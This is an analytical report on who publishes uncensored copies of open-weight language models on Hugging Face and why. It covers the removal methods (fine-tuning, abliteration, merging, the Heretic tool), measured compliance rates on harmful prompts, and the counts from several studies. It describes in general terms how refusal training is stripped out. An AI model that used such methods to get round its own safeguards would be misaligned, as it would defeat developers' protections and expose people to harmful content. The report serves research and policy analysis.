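# Who Makes Uncensored Versions of Open AI Models, and the Reasons They Give

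## What an uncensored model is and how it comes to be published

An uncensored model is a published copy of an open-weight language model whose weights someone has changed to make it refuse fewer requests. A language model is the kind of program behind a chatbot, which produces text in reply to text. Several large developers, including Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral AI, release language models that anyone can download. Before release, they train the models to refuse certain requests, such as writing a phishing email. Other people then publish altered copies that comply. Most of these people appear to be individuals or small teams. The reasons they give include a belief that users should decide what their own software does, an interest in erotic fiction, security testing and income.

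A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are learned in training and determine how the model responds. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse, close an account or change the model for everybody at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, and its developer cannot monitor or control the copies people download. Many people call these models "open-source", although the developer may not have released the code behind them.

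A refusal is a reply in which a model declines to do what a user asked. A model that has only learned to continue text from books and web pages has little tendency to refuse. Developers add that tendency in a later stage, usually called alignment or safety training, in which they collect judgements about better and worse answers and adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore change the model's tendency to refuse. Many commercial services also run a separate filter on the model's inputs and outputs. Switching off that filter is different from changing the weights, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, does not count it as uncensoring.

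People publish and download models on sites called model hubs. The largest is Hugging Face, which held over two million models in September 2025, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a survey by a Drexel University researcher who is also a lawyer. Each entry on a hub is a repository, which belongs to an account and holds a model's files. It usually includes a model card, a page of text from the uploader. The uploader may use the card to name the model they started from, describe the changes and warn about the results, or may leave it nearly empty. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of the use of uncensored models in cybercrime, Hugging Face does not screen out such models in advance and steps in only when users report them.

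Whether someone can run a model at home depends on its size. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a mid-range graphics card. Quantization means storing the weights at lower precision. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up about four gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop, though it loses some accuracy. The most common model size among the repositories that Sokhansanj collected was about eight billion weights, and more than half of the repositories contained files in GGUF, a format designed for consumer hardware.

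An uncensored model usually reaches its users through two accounts. The first, a producer, downloads a developer's model, removes its refusals and uploads the result under a new name. 10a Labs calls this repository an original. The second, a redistributor, converts the original into quantized formats and uploads them, so one altered model may appear in many repositories at once. As Sokhansanj points out, third parties who host a model need not require the login that its developer may require, and that makes later copies harder to trace.

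### The routes to fewer refusals

Producers reduce refusals in three main ways. Refusal-filtered fine-tuning trains the model further on examples with the refusals removed, so that it learns to answer where it used to decline. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, without further training. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, and if one of them is already uncensored, the result tends to be too.

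Lin and colleagues measured how much difference each method makes. For each method, they drew twelve models at random and gave the same 55 harmful requests to those models and to the originals they were made from. They counted a request as answered if the reply contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

| How the model came about | Share answered, new models | Share answered, source models |
|---|---|---|
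| Training or fine-tuning | 77.58% | 20.61% |
| Abliteration | 68.03% | 12.51% |
| Merging | 65.82% | 62.46% |
| Compression, almost always quantization | 68.11% | 71.90% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration remove refusals. Merging and quantization mostly preserve the behavior of their source models, which in those rows were largely uncensored already. The numbers are rough because the sample has only twelve models per method, the fine-tuning row also covers training on openly harmful material, and a rambling reply counts as an answer if it avoids the stock refusal phrases. But the gap between 12.51% and 68.03% is too wide for these faults to explain.

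### Hard cases for the definition

Under this definition, an uncensored model is one whose weights someone has changed in order to reduce refusals. Not all researchers require both the change and the intent, and this affects which models they count.

The model gpt-j-6b, which appeared on Hugging Face in March 2022, had no refusals to remove because its developers gave it no safety training. Lin and colleagues still count it as uncensored, because they use the word for any model that lacks proper safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. Their reason is that sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed on criminal forums, reportedly built it on gpt-j-6b, and criminals don't care whether a model lost its refusals or never had them. This broad definition is poorly suited to studying who removes refusals and why, because it includes developers who removed nothing. The three most downloaded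 models on Lin and colleagues' list are Mistral AI's own releases, with about 42.5 million downloads between them. The study's average of 15,461 downloads over 11,598 models implies a total of roughly 179 million, so these three models account for nearly a quarter of all downloads in the study. Under the narrower definition, which covers only models whose refusals someone removed, gpt-j-6b and the Mistral releases are not uncensored.

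Models that lose their refusals by accident are harder to classify. Someone may fine-tune a model on romantic fiction to get livelier dialogue and find that it now answers requests it used to refuse. Qi and colleagues described this effect in a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Such a model falls outside the definition because nobody set out to reduce its refusals. But it may behave exactly like a model that meets the definition, and its weights don't show what the creator intended. An outsider has to infer the purpose from the repository's name, the card and whatever else the creator has written, all of which can mislead. Keyword searches add to the problem. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for "roleplay" as well as "uncensored" and similar words, so the 8,608 repositories in that survey probably include some whose creators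 never considered refusals.

An uncensored model answers plain requests that the original model would normally refuse, and it does so for everyone who downloads it. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to trick a model into answering such a request, for instance by wrapping it in a story. A single reply may look similar, but a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the next person who makes a plain request still gets a refusal. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also train against the trick or filter it out, whereas the original developer cannot repair downloaded copies of an uncensored model.

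A quantized copy of an uncensored model counts as uncensored because its weights derive from altered ones, but it is not an original, since the redistributor who made it did not remove any refusals. A study that counts repositories without separating copies from originals will overstate how often people remove refusals.

### Testing the label

Anyone can put "uncensored" in a repository's name, so the name is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Sokhansanj tested this by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and to five unmodified ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral AI. A language model drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj edited each by hand and avoided the standard test sets because creators might have used them to remove refusals. All but three of the prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak wording.

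OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the replies into six categories. To check its judgments, Sokhansanj labelled 300 randomly chosen replies himself and compared the labels from five candidate models with his own. GPT-5 chose the same category 99.3% of the time and agreed on whether the tested model had complied 99.7% of the time. For the weakest candidate, Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 57.3% and 68.3%. GPT-5's agreement was strong, but it was with only one person's labels, and a second annotator might have drawn the line between a partial answer and a refusal somewhere else.

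The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests for prejudiced content, perhaps because the people who remove refusals care less about that category.

Both averages count partial answers as compliance. Nonsense and technical failures count as non-compliance, which slightly lowers the modified models' average, since about 3% of their replies were of that kind. One DeepSeek release complied with 39% of the prompts without modification, which raises the unmodified average a good deal; the other four unmodified models average about 14%. "Unsafe" is also a broad category here. Sokhansanj wrote some prompts to match European law and others to match Chinese regulations, and one based on the Chinese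 regulations asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people outside China would call refusing that request censorship in the ordinary sense.

The choice of models matters more than any of this. Sokhansanj took candidates that already looked modified and favoured the largest and most recent in each family, so we cannot infer from the result what share of the 8,608 repositories behave as their names suggest. Most of the 20 modified models also had no exact counterpart among the five unmodified ones. Going by the names, only three of the five were starting points for any of the 20. Lin and colleagues avoided this second problem by tracing models to their sources, and they found a difference in the same direction. Across all the models they tested, uncensored models complied with 69.29% of requests, compared with 23.12% for the rest.

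Other writers sometimes quote different figures for Sokhansanj's test. Sokhansanj's September 2025 preprint, which had the same title as the later journal article but had not been peer reviewed, gave 74.1% for modified models and 18.8% for unmodified ones. 10a Labs still cited the 74.1% a year later. The 80.0% and 19.2% come from the October 2025 journal article, to which Sokhansanj added a two-page notice in January 2026.

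### From WizardLM to Heretic

The practice took its present form in 2023. WizardLM was a family of models from a group at Microsoft, and Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes under his own name, released versions of it with "Uncensored" in the title. He had trained them on examples without the refusals because he believed users should be able to choose a model's values. Lin and colleagues still give WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a leading example of the approach. The method took time and money, since the producer had to prepare training data and pay for computing. Sokhansanj found that uploads rose in waves from the middle of 2023 onwards, which appeared to follow the release of new open-weight models from Meta, Mistral AI and others.

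In 2024 Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper on which abliteration is based. While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern across that list. According to the blog post *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety*, the researchers found that refusal in several popular chat models depended on a single such pattern. When they removed it, refusals fell, and when they added it, the models refused even harmless requests. The second result suggests that the pattern causes refusals and does not merely accompany them. Producers could therefore remove refusals without retraining a model.

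Late in 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration and that its project page describes as "fully automatic censorship removal". It searches automatically for an edit that reduces refusals while changing the model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Before Heretic, according to 10a Labs, abliteration required a working knowledge of how these models function internally. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic on Hugging Face in October 2025 and 132 original models in November, more than half of that month's total. The number of producers grew along with the output.

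## Who makes these models and who repackages them

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts that published uncensored models of their own making between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 400 of those accounts joined after Heretic came out. The account with the most uncensored repositories, mradermacher, mostly publishes quantized copies of models that were already uncensored. 10a Labs attributes 2,905 such repositories to it, about fifteen times the 192 originals from huihui-ai, one of the leading producers. Ranking accounts by number of repositories therefore puts a file-conversion team ahead of the people who remove refusals.

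### Four kinds of work

Writers on the subject often use "creator" for people in four different roles. Producers remove a model's refusals, and redistributors repackage the results. Toolmakers write the software or instructions that producers use. Commissioning companies ask producers to make uncensored models for services the companies sell. One person can fill several of these roles, but a motive for one may not explain another. For example, a redistributor's reason for converting thousands of files a year is seldom also a reason for removing refusals.

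Repository names often show who did what to a model. In a 2026 listing on Hugging Face, one mradermacher entry has a name that starts with "Huihui-Qwen3-Coder" and ends with "abliterated-i1-GGUF". Alibaba trained Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, and huihui-ai abliterated it. The mradermacher team then converted the result to the GGUF format using one of its own quantization methods, which it labels "i1". The entry had 35,200 downloads, which are evidence of demand for huihui-ai's altered model even though they appear under mradermacher's name.

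Toolmakers' influence doesn't depend on how much they upload, so a count of repositories can easily miss them. After Arditi and colleagues published their paper on the refusal direction in 2024, an account called FailSpy turned the finding into a software library. Maxime Labonne, who publishes as mlabonne, wrote a guide to the technique that newcomers still use, and has also released abliterated models. Weidmann's Heretic followed late in 2025. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Heretic accounted for 54% of the new originals in the first quarter of 2026. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the other 46% would still come to more than 89 a month. But some of those may also have been made with Heretic, because 10a Labs could not identify the tool behind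 17% of all originals and classed them only as abliteration.

Venice.ai is the clearest example of a company that commissions uncensored models. It sells access to 144 models, most of them made by others, and it commissioned a version of Mistral Small from Eric Hartford, the developer behind the Dolphin family. 10a Labs describes Venice as both a consumer and a producer of uncensored models, but for this model, at least, Hartford was the producer, since he changed the weights. Other accounts, including mradermacher and Triangle104, then made 73 repackaged copies, so this one order involved three of the four roles.

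### How 10a Labs separated the two populations

10a Labs found 17,727 candidate repositories on Hugging Face by searching for 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collecting everything published by 15 producers it already knew to be prolific. GPT-5 sorted each repository as an original, a compressed copy, a merge, a malicious dataset or a false hit. It kept 12,360, including 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies.

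From these labels, the firm counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and found that 24% of the producers also redistribute. About 250 accounts are therefore in both groups, out of about 1,800 altogether. Some overlap is natural, because producers who want people to use their models have reason to supply versions that fit those people's computers. But most producers and most redistributors don't do both.

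The producer count is less certain than the phrase "at least" suggests. 10a Labs missed some accounts because it did not search other hubs, such as China's ModelScope. But an account needed only one original model to count as a producer, and 61% of producers, more than 600 accounts, had exactly one. Their classification therefore depended on a single GPT-5 label. 10a Labs did not check those labels against human judgment or measure how often they were wrong. If GPT-5 mistook a quantized copy for an original, the account that redistributed it would be counted as a producer.

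Merges are also hard to classify, because someone who blends two uncensored models makes a new model without removing any refusals. 10a Labs puts the 547 merges in a separate category, so a person who publishes only merges may count as neither a maker nor a repackager.

### Selectivity

Some repackagers seek out uncensored models, and others convert nearly everything that appears on the hub. 10a Labs tries to separate them with a measure it calls selectivity, the percentage of an account's output that is uncensored models. High selectivity suggests that the account exists to distribute uncensored models, and low selectivity suggests that they are a by-product. These are the five largest redistributors in its data.

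| Account | Uncensored copies | Selectivity | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 80% | Team with a public request queue |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 74% | Account no longer on the hub |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 6% | Student developer with more than 26,000 models |
| mlx-community | 218 | 45% | About 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers |
| tensorblock | 127 | "Low" | Three-person automated conversion service |

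Both mradermacher and RichardErkhov rank near the top by number of uncensored copies, but they differ in what share of their repositories is uncensored. RichardErkhov's 364 are a small part of an attempt to convert models in bulk, which includes uncensored ones incidentally. On the stated figures, four out of five mradermacher repositories are uncensored, which looks like a deliberate preference.

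The stated percentages do not follow from the firm's own definition, however. RichardErkhov's 364 copies are 1.4% of 26,000, not 6%. If mradermacher's 2,905 copies were 80% of its output, the account would have about 3,600 repositories in total. But it already held 5,401 models in 2024, according to a visitor, sin2piusc, in *Info*, and 11,687 by November of that year, according to a participant in *Join the force*, a thread started by RichardErkhov. Even if the account had stopped growing then, 2,905 would be about 25% of its output.

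10a Labs may have divided by something other than total output, such as the number of repositories its keyword search returned. That would explain the high figure for mradermacher but not the 6% for RichardErkhov, which would require more false hits from that one account than the whole search produced. mradermacher still has the higher uncensored share after the correction, since it would need about 200,000 repositories for that share to fall to 1.4%. But the 80% doesn't show that the team exists mainly to spread uncensored models. By these numbers, most of the models it converts are not uncensored, unless a large share of its uncensored models have names and cards that the keyword search would miss.

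### The leading producers

The table lists the main producers and what each publishes. Its figures come from 10a Labs, except the download counts, which come from 2026 hub listings. These listings normally count one repository's downloads over the past month, and one person may download a model several times.

| Account | What it publishes | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| huihui-ai | Abliterated models, 61% of them from Chinese developers' models | 192 originals |
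| MuXodious | Models altered with Heretic, 83% from Western developers' models | 72 model families in 79 days |
| SicariusSicariiStuff | Refusal-filtered fine-tunes | Active since at least January 2024 |
| DavidAU | Merged and uncensored models, 69% from Western developers' models | 42,500 downloads for one merged model |
| Eric Hartford (dphn) | The Dolphin family | 1,566 repositories of all kinds |
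| HauhauCS | Uncensored versions of Alibaba's Qwen models | 796,000 downloads for one model |

huihui-ai's influence comes largely from what others do with its work. Other accounts have made about 1,800 repackaged copies of its 192 originals, or more than nine for each, while the average for all originals is 2.4. Its preference for Chinese developers' models is milder than the 61% suggests. Chinese models supplied 1% of new uncensored repositories at the start of 2024, but 55% by the second quarter of 2025 and between 43% and 51% since then. 10a Labs thinks producers choose Alibaba's Qwen models mainly because so many people already use them, and a producer who follows the popular releases would end up not far from huihui-ai's mixture.

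MuXodious and SicariusSicariiStuff work very differently. MuXodious used Heretic to process almost one new model family a day. SicariusSicariiStuff was publishing fine-tuned models nearly two years before Heretic existed. The account may be older still, because 10a Labs did not examine any months before January 2024.

DavidAU both makes and repackages models. One of the account's most popular models combines eight small Llama models, and its name includes both "uncensored" and "abliterated". The account also publishes its own GGUF files, so users can run the model without waiting for a redistributor. In a Hugging Face listing, a second merge of the same kind had 8,660 downloads, while a version of Google's Gemma 4 with "HERETIC" in its name had 245. Because downloads vary this much, counting these repositories equally would give a poor idea of what people use.

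10a Labs writes that Eric Hartford has published 1,566 repositories, including compressed copies under the dphn account. If all of them were originals, he would have published more than the 22 most prolific producers combined, who made about 1,080. His total must therefore include many copies, and perhaps models that are not uncensored at all, so it is not comparable to huihui-ai's 192. Use by other programs is a better sign of Dolphin's reach. 10a Labs found 499 public software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing program code, that rely on a Dolphin model, compared with 109 for huihui-ai. It credits this mainly to Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, which includes Dolphin in its built-in catalogue.

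Profiles of the accounts in this field go out of date within months. 10a Labs, using data ending in March 2026, did not profile HauhauCS. That spring, the user QWAw's collection *Uncensored* consisted of one HauhauCS model with 796,000 downloads and about 1,390 likes. In June, HauhauCS was first on *Community contributors*, a page on which Hugging Face thanks its users. huihui-ai was fourth, DavidAU fifth and mradermacher seventh, while MuXodious and SicariusSicariiStuff were absent. Hugging Face does not explain the order, so first place doesn't prove that HauhauCS had the most users or the most models.

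### mradermacher and its request queue

mradermacher began as one person's side project. In *model requests*, the account's page of questions and answers, the founder calls it a throwaway account opened "to goof around" and dates the first conversions to early 2024. TheBloke, an account that had been the founder's usual source of GGUF files, "had vanished", so the founder quantized a few models for private use and then uploaded them to save others the trouble. As the number of formats grew, the founder's scripts grew with them.

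Others joined mradermacher. nicoboss contributed hardware and electricity, and nearly all the heavier computation now runs on nicoboss's machines. Guilherme34 helped get access to models that developers had put behind a login. In November 2024, RichardErkhov, who had been competing with mradermacher to convert the most models, proposed that they work together and offered a server. In 2026, simonko912 took over requests and the queue of models. The founder describes the equipment as a modest set of eight servers, five of which have processors from about 2013, plus a home computer.

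Anyone can ask for a conversion by opening a public discussion. Guilherme34 (2024), in *Quantize this*, asked for one of his own models to be converted on 30 December 2024, and the full reply, "yup", came the same day. That was thread 524. By May 2026, when the user Tralalabs posted a request in *Quant dis one plsss*, the queue had 2,448 threads, an average of more than 100 new ones a month. 10a Labs counts about 3,000 discussions, but may have included threads elsewhere on the account.

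10a Labs concludes that some redistributors run request-driven pipelines, which respond to user demand rather than producers' releases. This is only partly right for mradermacher, whose founder had chosen most of the models it converted as of late 2024. The account held 11,687 repositories in November 2024, and the queue had just over 500 threads a few weeks later. The founder usually makes two repositories per model, so there were about eleven converted models per thread. A thread can cover more than one model, but the founder told sin2piusc in 2024 that most of the conversions were not requests. In *Join the force*, a participant marvels at how quickly the founder decides whether a model is worth converting.

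By the founder's account, the choice of models does not depend on whether they are uncensored. In 2024 the founder, using the name Michael Radermacher, offered to "fill the gaps", especially for older, obscure or very large models that few others would convert. Abliterated models by little-known producers and ordinary models by little-known universities both fit that description well. The team's question-and-answer page invites people to request any model.

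### Accounts that disappear

Triangle104 was the second-largest redistributor in 10a Labs' data, with 936 compressed copies. The firm reports that the profile and all its models have disappeared from Hugging Face since data collection ended in March 2026, but does not give a cause.

Triangle104's profile from around that time suggests the account was already winding down. Its latest upload was about a month old, and the one before it had come some six months earlier. The account sorted its models into collections by developer, with others for role-play and code, and included both plain and abliterated versions of Microsoft's Phi models. 10a Labs believes Triangle104 picked models by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their names and descriptions. This is hard to confirm, because 10a Labs searched for such words itself and would have found mostly models of that kind however Triangle104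 picked them.

Hugging Face, which acts on user reports, may have taken down Triangle104's account after a complaint, or the owner may have deleted it. In early 2026, repackagers were discussing storage limits and charges in a thread called *QUANTING UPDATE*. One group with about 50 terabytes of files defended its plan to delete old ones, though it regretted doing so because few others convert models to the format it specialises in and some versions would have no replacement. Triangle104 had good reason to think about storage too, so attributing the account's disappearance to moderation is a guess.

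10a Labs argues from the case that removal achieves little, because the account's 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies". This is plausible, but the firm does not show it. If the repositories are gone, the only versions left are those people had already downloaded, the producers' originals, and other redistributors' conversions of them. A popular model will have several of these. 10a Labs does not report how many of the 936 have an equivalent still on the hub, which would settle the question.

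TheBloke, the earlier source that mradermacher's founder missed, was the best-known account for quantized models in 2023 but stopped uploading in early 2024. Within months, mradermacher and others took over the work of converting new models. TheBloke's existing files remained available, and in June 2026 Hugging Face still listed the account on its community contributors page.

### One account, several people

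All these counts treat each account as a unit, but an account can belong to one person or a team, and one person can have several accounts. mradermacher's profile at first displayed one man's name. The founder renamed it "team mradermacher" after RichardErkhov joined, and now describes Michael Radermacher as a fictional character. The mlx-community account has thousands of members. An early huihui-ai profile showed a user account that belonged to two organisations, one of them also called huihui.ai, so it is unclear how many people are behind this leading producer.

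Repository counts also depend on how many repositories each account makes per model. In *Llama*, a collection on the old profile, Triangle104 gave a single model six repositories, one for each file size. mradermacher usually makes two per model. If both habits held throughout, Triangle104's 936 repositories would represent about 156 models and mradermacher's 2,905 about 1,450. mradermacher would then have repackaged about nine times as many models as Triangle104, with about three times as many repositories.

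Some people also both produce and redistribute models, using different accounts. On a separate account, nicoboss, who describes himself as a member of team mradermacher, publishes models that he has abliterated, including versions of the Swiss model Apertus and ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Most have only a few dozen downloads. Counting by account misses this overlap because nicoboss is listed as a producer and mradermacher as a redistributor. The 24% figure therefore probably understates how often the same person does both.

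10a Labs says it did not try to connect accounts to people, as a matter of policy, because doing so could expose private identities. Its figures therefore don't show how many individuals are involved. Second accounts raise the count of 1,055 producers relative to the number of people, teams lower it, and nobody has measured either effect. The firm also reports that redistributors take models from producers without any coordination that it could observe. That may be true of most of the 1,800 accounts, but the largest and third-largest redistributors belong to the same team, and at least one other member of that team makes uncensored models himself.

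## How concentrated the uploading is

A few accounts publish most of the repackaged copies of uncensored models, and a few receive most of the downloads. Many more people do the work of removing refusals. Researchers usually describe concentration with a top-k share, the percentage of a total held by the k largest accounts. For example, if the three busiest accounts published 20, 15 and 10 of 100 models, the top-3 share would be 45%. For uncensored models, the share varies greatly depending on whether one counts originals, repackaged copies, all repositories or downloads.

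| Measure | Total | Largest accounts | Their share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3,471 | 22 of 1,055 producers | 31% | 10a Labs |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 | 3 of 1,011 redistributors | 52% | 10a Labs |
| All model repositories | 12,182 | 10 | 45% | 10a Labs |
| All model repositories | 8,608 | 20 of 1,303 accounts | 54% | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| Downloads | 43.1 million | 5 of 1,303 accounts | 60.6% | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
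| Downloads | 43.1 million | 10 of 1,303 accounts | 76.8% | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| Downloads | 43.1 million | 20 of 1,303 accounts | 85.8% | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |

The figure of 12,182 is the firm's total of 12,360 repositories minus the 178 that hold datasets. The 20 accounts with the most downloads hold 54% of the repositories, so the 20 accounts with the most repositories must hold at least 54%.

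### Originals and copies

The 22 largest producers published 31% of the 3,471 originals, or about 1,080 models, an average of 49 each. The other 1,033 producers published about 2,400, or 2.3 each. About 640 of them (61% of all producers) published exactly one model, which leaves roughly 390 accounts with about 1,750 models, or 4.5 each. So about half of all originals come from this middle group, people who have removed refusals a handful of times. 10a Labs does not give the shares for earlier dates, so we can't tell whether the producers who arrived after Heretic made the work more or less concentrated.

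The 52% for copies and the 31% for originals are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of three accounts and the second is the share of 22. The firm gives no top-3 share for originals, but the most it reports for any account is huihui-ai's 192. Three producers of that size would hold 16.6% of originals, a rough ceiling that is less than a third of the share of copies held by the three largest redistributors. mradermacher alone published 36% of all copies, a larger share than the 22 leading producers have of originals. mradermacher and RichardErkhov belong to the same team, and together they published 40% of copies.

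Outside the largest uploaders, redistributors and producers look more alike. The five largest redistributors hold 56% of the copies, and the remaining 1,006 average 3.6 copies each, compared with 2.3 originals for an ordinary producer.

Redistributors also concentrate on certain producers' work. Others made roughly 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's models, about 22% of all copies, although huihui-ai made only 5.5% of all originals. The programs that use uncensored models are similarly concentrated. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on GitHub, and 499 (30%) rely on Eric Hartford's Dolphin family.

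Ten accounts hold 45% of all model repositories, but most of those repositories are repackaged copies. The 45% comes to about 5,480 repositories, and 3,841 of them are copies uploaded by mradermacher and Triangle104. The figure therefore greatly overstates how much of the refusal removal these ten accounts do.

10a Labs calls redistribution the "narrowest point" of the supply and argues that changes at a few of these accounts would affect more of the supply than comparable changes among producers. The market shares support this in the short run, but an account with a large share is a bottleneck only if others could not easily replace it. Other accounts can take over because conversion needs no uncensoring skill and the producers' originals stay on the hub, as happened after TheBloke stopped uploading.

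### Downloads

Downloads are more concentrated than repositories. The 20 accounts with the most downloads host 54% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data and receive 85.8% of the downloads. Those accounts average about 8,000 downloads per repository, compared with about 1,500 for everyone else.

mradermacher is an exception among the leaders. It hosts 18.5% of the repositories and receives 21.5% of the downloads, so its lead comes almost entirely from how much it publishes. The other four accounts in the top five must share about 39% of all downloads between them, which is nearly twice mradermacher's part.

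The ranking also favors accounts whose files have been available longer, because it counts cumulative downloads. TheBloke is among the 20 most downloaded accounts, although it had published almost nothing for a year and a half when Sokhansanj collected the data in September 2025. Producers who began that summer had had little time to gather downloads.

### The "top 5%" error

Some writers have misquoted the download figures, and the mistake started in the original article. In his abstract, Sokhansanj writes that "the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads", but in the body he gives 60.6% as the share of the top five accounts. Five is about 0.4% of the 1,303 accounts, whereas 5% would be 65.

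The error is visible from the abstract alone, because the same sentence puts the top 20 accounts' share of downloads at nearly 86%. The top 65 accounts include those 20, so their share must be at least 85.8%. "Over 60%" is technically true, but it understates their share by at least 25 percentage points.

Sokhansanj found that five accounts received 60.6% of tracked downloads. 10a Labs repeats the mistaken percentage sign, writing that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the uncensored models in his study. It also replaces downloads with models, and providers, many of whom only repackage, with producers. Sokhansanj does not report a figure for the top 5%'s share of models, but 10a Labs's statement may happen to be close if "producers" means all accounts. The 20 most downloaded accounts host 54% of the repositories, and the next 45 would need only about 12 each to bring the top 5% to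 60%.

### How the two studies found their models

Both studies started with keyword searches. Sokhansanj's program searched the names, tags and model cards of repositories for about 18 words and word fragments, including "roleplay", "unlock" and "unsafe". The last two are weak evidence that anyone removed refusals, because people may also use them to advertise new abilities or to warn that a model can produce unsafe text. Sokhansanj then filtered out image generators, speech recognisers and other programs that do not produce text, but kept doubtful cases. None of the filters checked whether anyone had reduced a model's refusals, so mradermacher's 1,593 repositories can include converted copies of ordinary role-play models.

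10a Labs should have fewer of these false hits, because GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of the firm's search results. If the same proportion of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were false hits, about 6,000 would remain. This is only a rough estimate, because the two searches used different keywords.

Lin and colleagues tested how often such methods go wrong. They tried several ways of sorting 2,436 models that they had already labelled from the models' descriptions, half as uncensored and half as censored.

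- Matching keywords put 74.18% of the models in the right group.
- Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that read the same descriptions, got 85.43% right.
- The researchers' own method, which also used the links between models and the data used to train them, got 98.85% right.

Guessing would get about half right, so keywords alone work poorly. Because the correct answers also came from descriptions, the test measures how well each method recovers what uploaders wrote, and a misleading description would produce a wrong label with any of them. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Llama 3.3 and probably made fewer mistakes in the firm's unchecked labels.

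#### Effects on the top-k shares

Mislabelling small producers would affect the top-22 share much less than the count of producers. If GPT-5 had mislabelled a tenth of the accounts with one original, and those 64 were really redistributors, the number of producers would fall from 1,055 to about 990, but the share of the 22 largest would rise only from 31% to 31.6%. Even if every single-model producer had been mislabelled, the share would be 38%.

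A larger problem is that 10a Labs collected everything from 15 prolific producers but relied on keywords to find models from everyone else. It would probably have missed any uncensored model from another producer that had an uninformative name and an empty card. This inflates the share of the largest accounts.

How far the top-22 share is overstated depends on what the search missed. If the firm found all the originals of the 22 leading producers but only three-quarters of everyone else's, the true total would be about 4,270 originals and the top-22 share would be 25%. If it found only half of everyone else's, the share would be 18%. The true effect is probably smaller than in either example, because people who publish uncensored models usually want others to find them and put a suitable word in the name. 10a Labs could settle this by reporting how many of the 15 accounts' originals its keywords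 would have found without the extra collection.

The two datasets also cover different periods. Sokhansanj stopped collecting on 9 September 2025, two months before the first Heretic models appeared. 10a Labs leaves out everything published before January 2024, including the first wave of uncensored models and nearly all of TheBloke's output. By the firm's monthly averages, about 1,500 of its 3,471 originals came out after Heretic's release, so Sokhansanj could not have included them.

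The two studies still give similar figures for the largest account, mradermacher. It hosts 18.5% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data, and its 2,905 copies are about 24% of the model repositories in the 10a Labs data. Neither figure is exact, but two quite different study designs both indicate that one team hosts about a fifth of all uncensored repositories.

### What a download count measures

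Hugging Face publishes download counts for the past month and for all time, but not the number of people who made those downloads. Sokhansanj explains that someone who runs a model on a fresh rented machine each day may download it each time, while someone who keeps the file at home downloads it once. He could not get download counts for 837 of the repositories, nearly a tenth of the total.

*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, describes how download counts can be too high or too low. Automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the counts, especially for small models. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download. The report still finds that other evidence of use correlates strongly with Hugging Face downloads. That is a reason to trust large differences between accounts, such as the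 gap between the top 20 and the rest, and to ignore small ones.

Hugging Face's numbers probably miss little use of uncensored models through hosting companies. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Downloads through Ollama's own catalogue are a bigger gap. Of the GitHub projects that 10a Labs examined, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's numbers therefore probably understate the use of Hartford's Dolphin models, which are in Ollama's catalogue.

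Sokhansanj's download figures also appear to conflict with each other. He reports over 9.2 million downloads for mradermacher, whose repositories are nearly all in the GGUF format, but only 2.76 million for a group of more than 4,500 GGUF repositories, almost all of those in his data. Part of a group can't have more downloads than the whole. He may have used all-time counts for one figure and monthly counts for the other, but he does not say so. The top-5, top-10 and top-20 shares may all come from one consistent set of counts, in which case this problem does not affect them. He has published his code and data, so someone could check.

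### Why the totals differ

Published counts of uncensored models range from about 6,000 to more than 15,000, and later counts are not always higher. The highest comes from an online catalogue of abliterated models, whose operators published their own count in September 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported one of the lowest in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

| Source | Total | Date | What it includes |
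|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Any text model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | September 2025 | Text models that match a keyword list |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Early March 2026 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets published since January 2024 |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" |
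| Online catalogue | Over 15,000 | September 2026 | Abliterated models and repackaged copies, from more than 3,600 authors |

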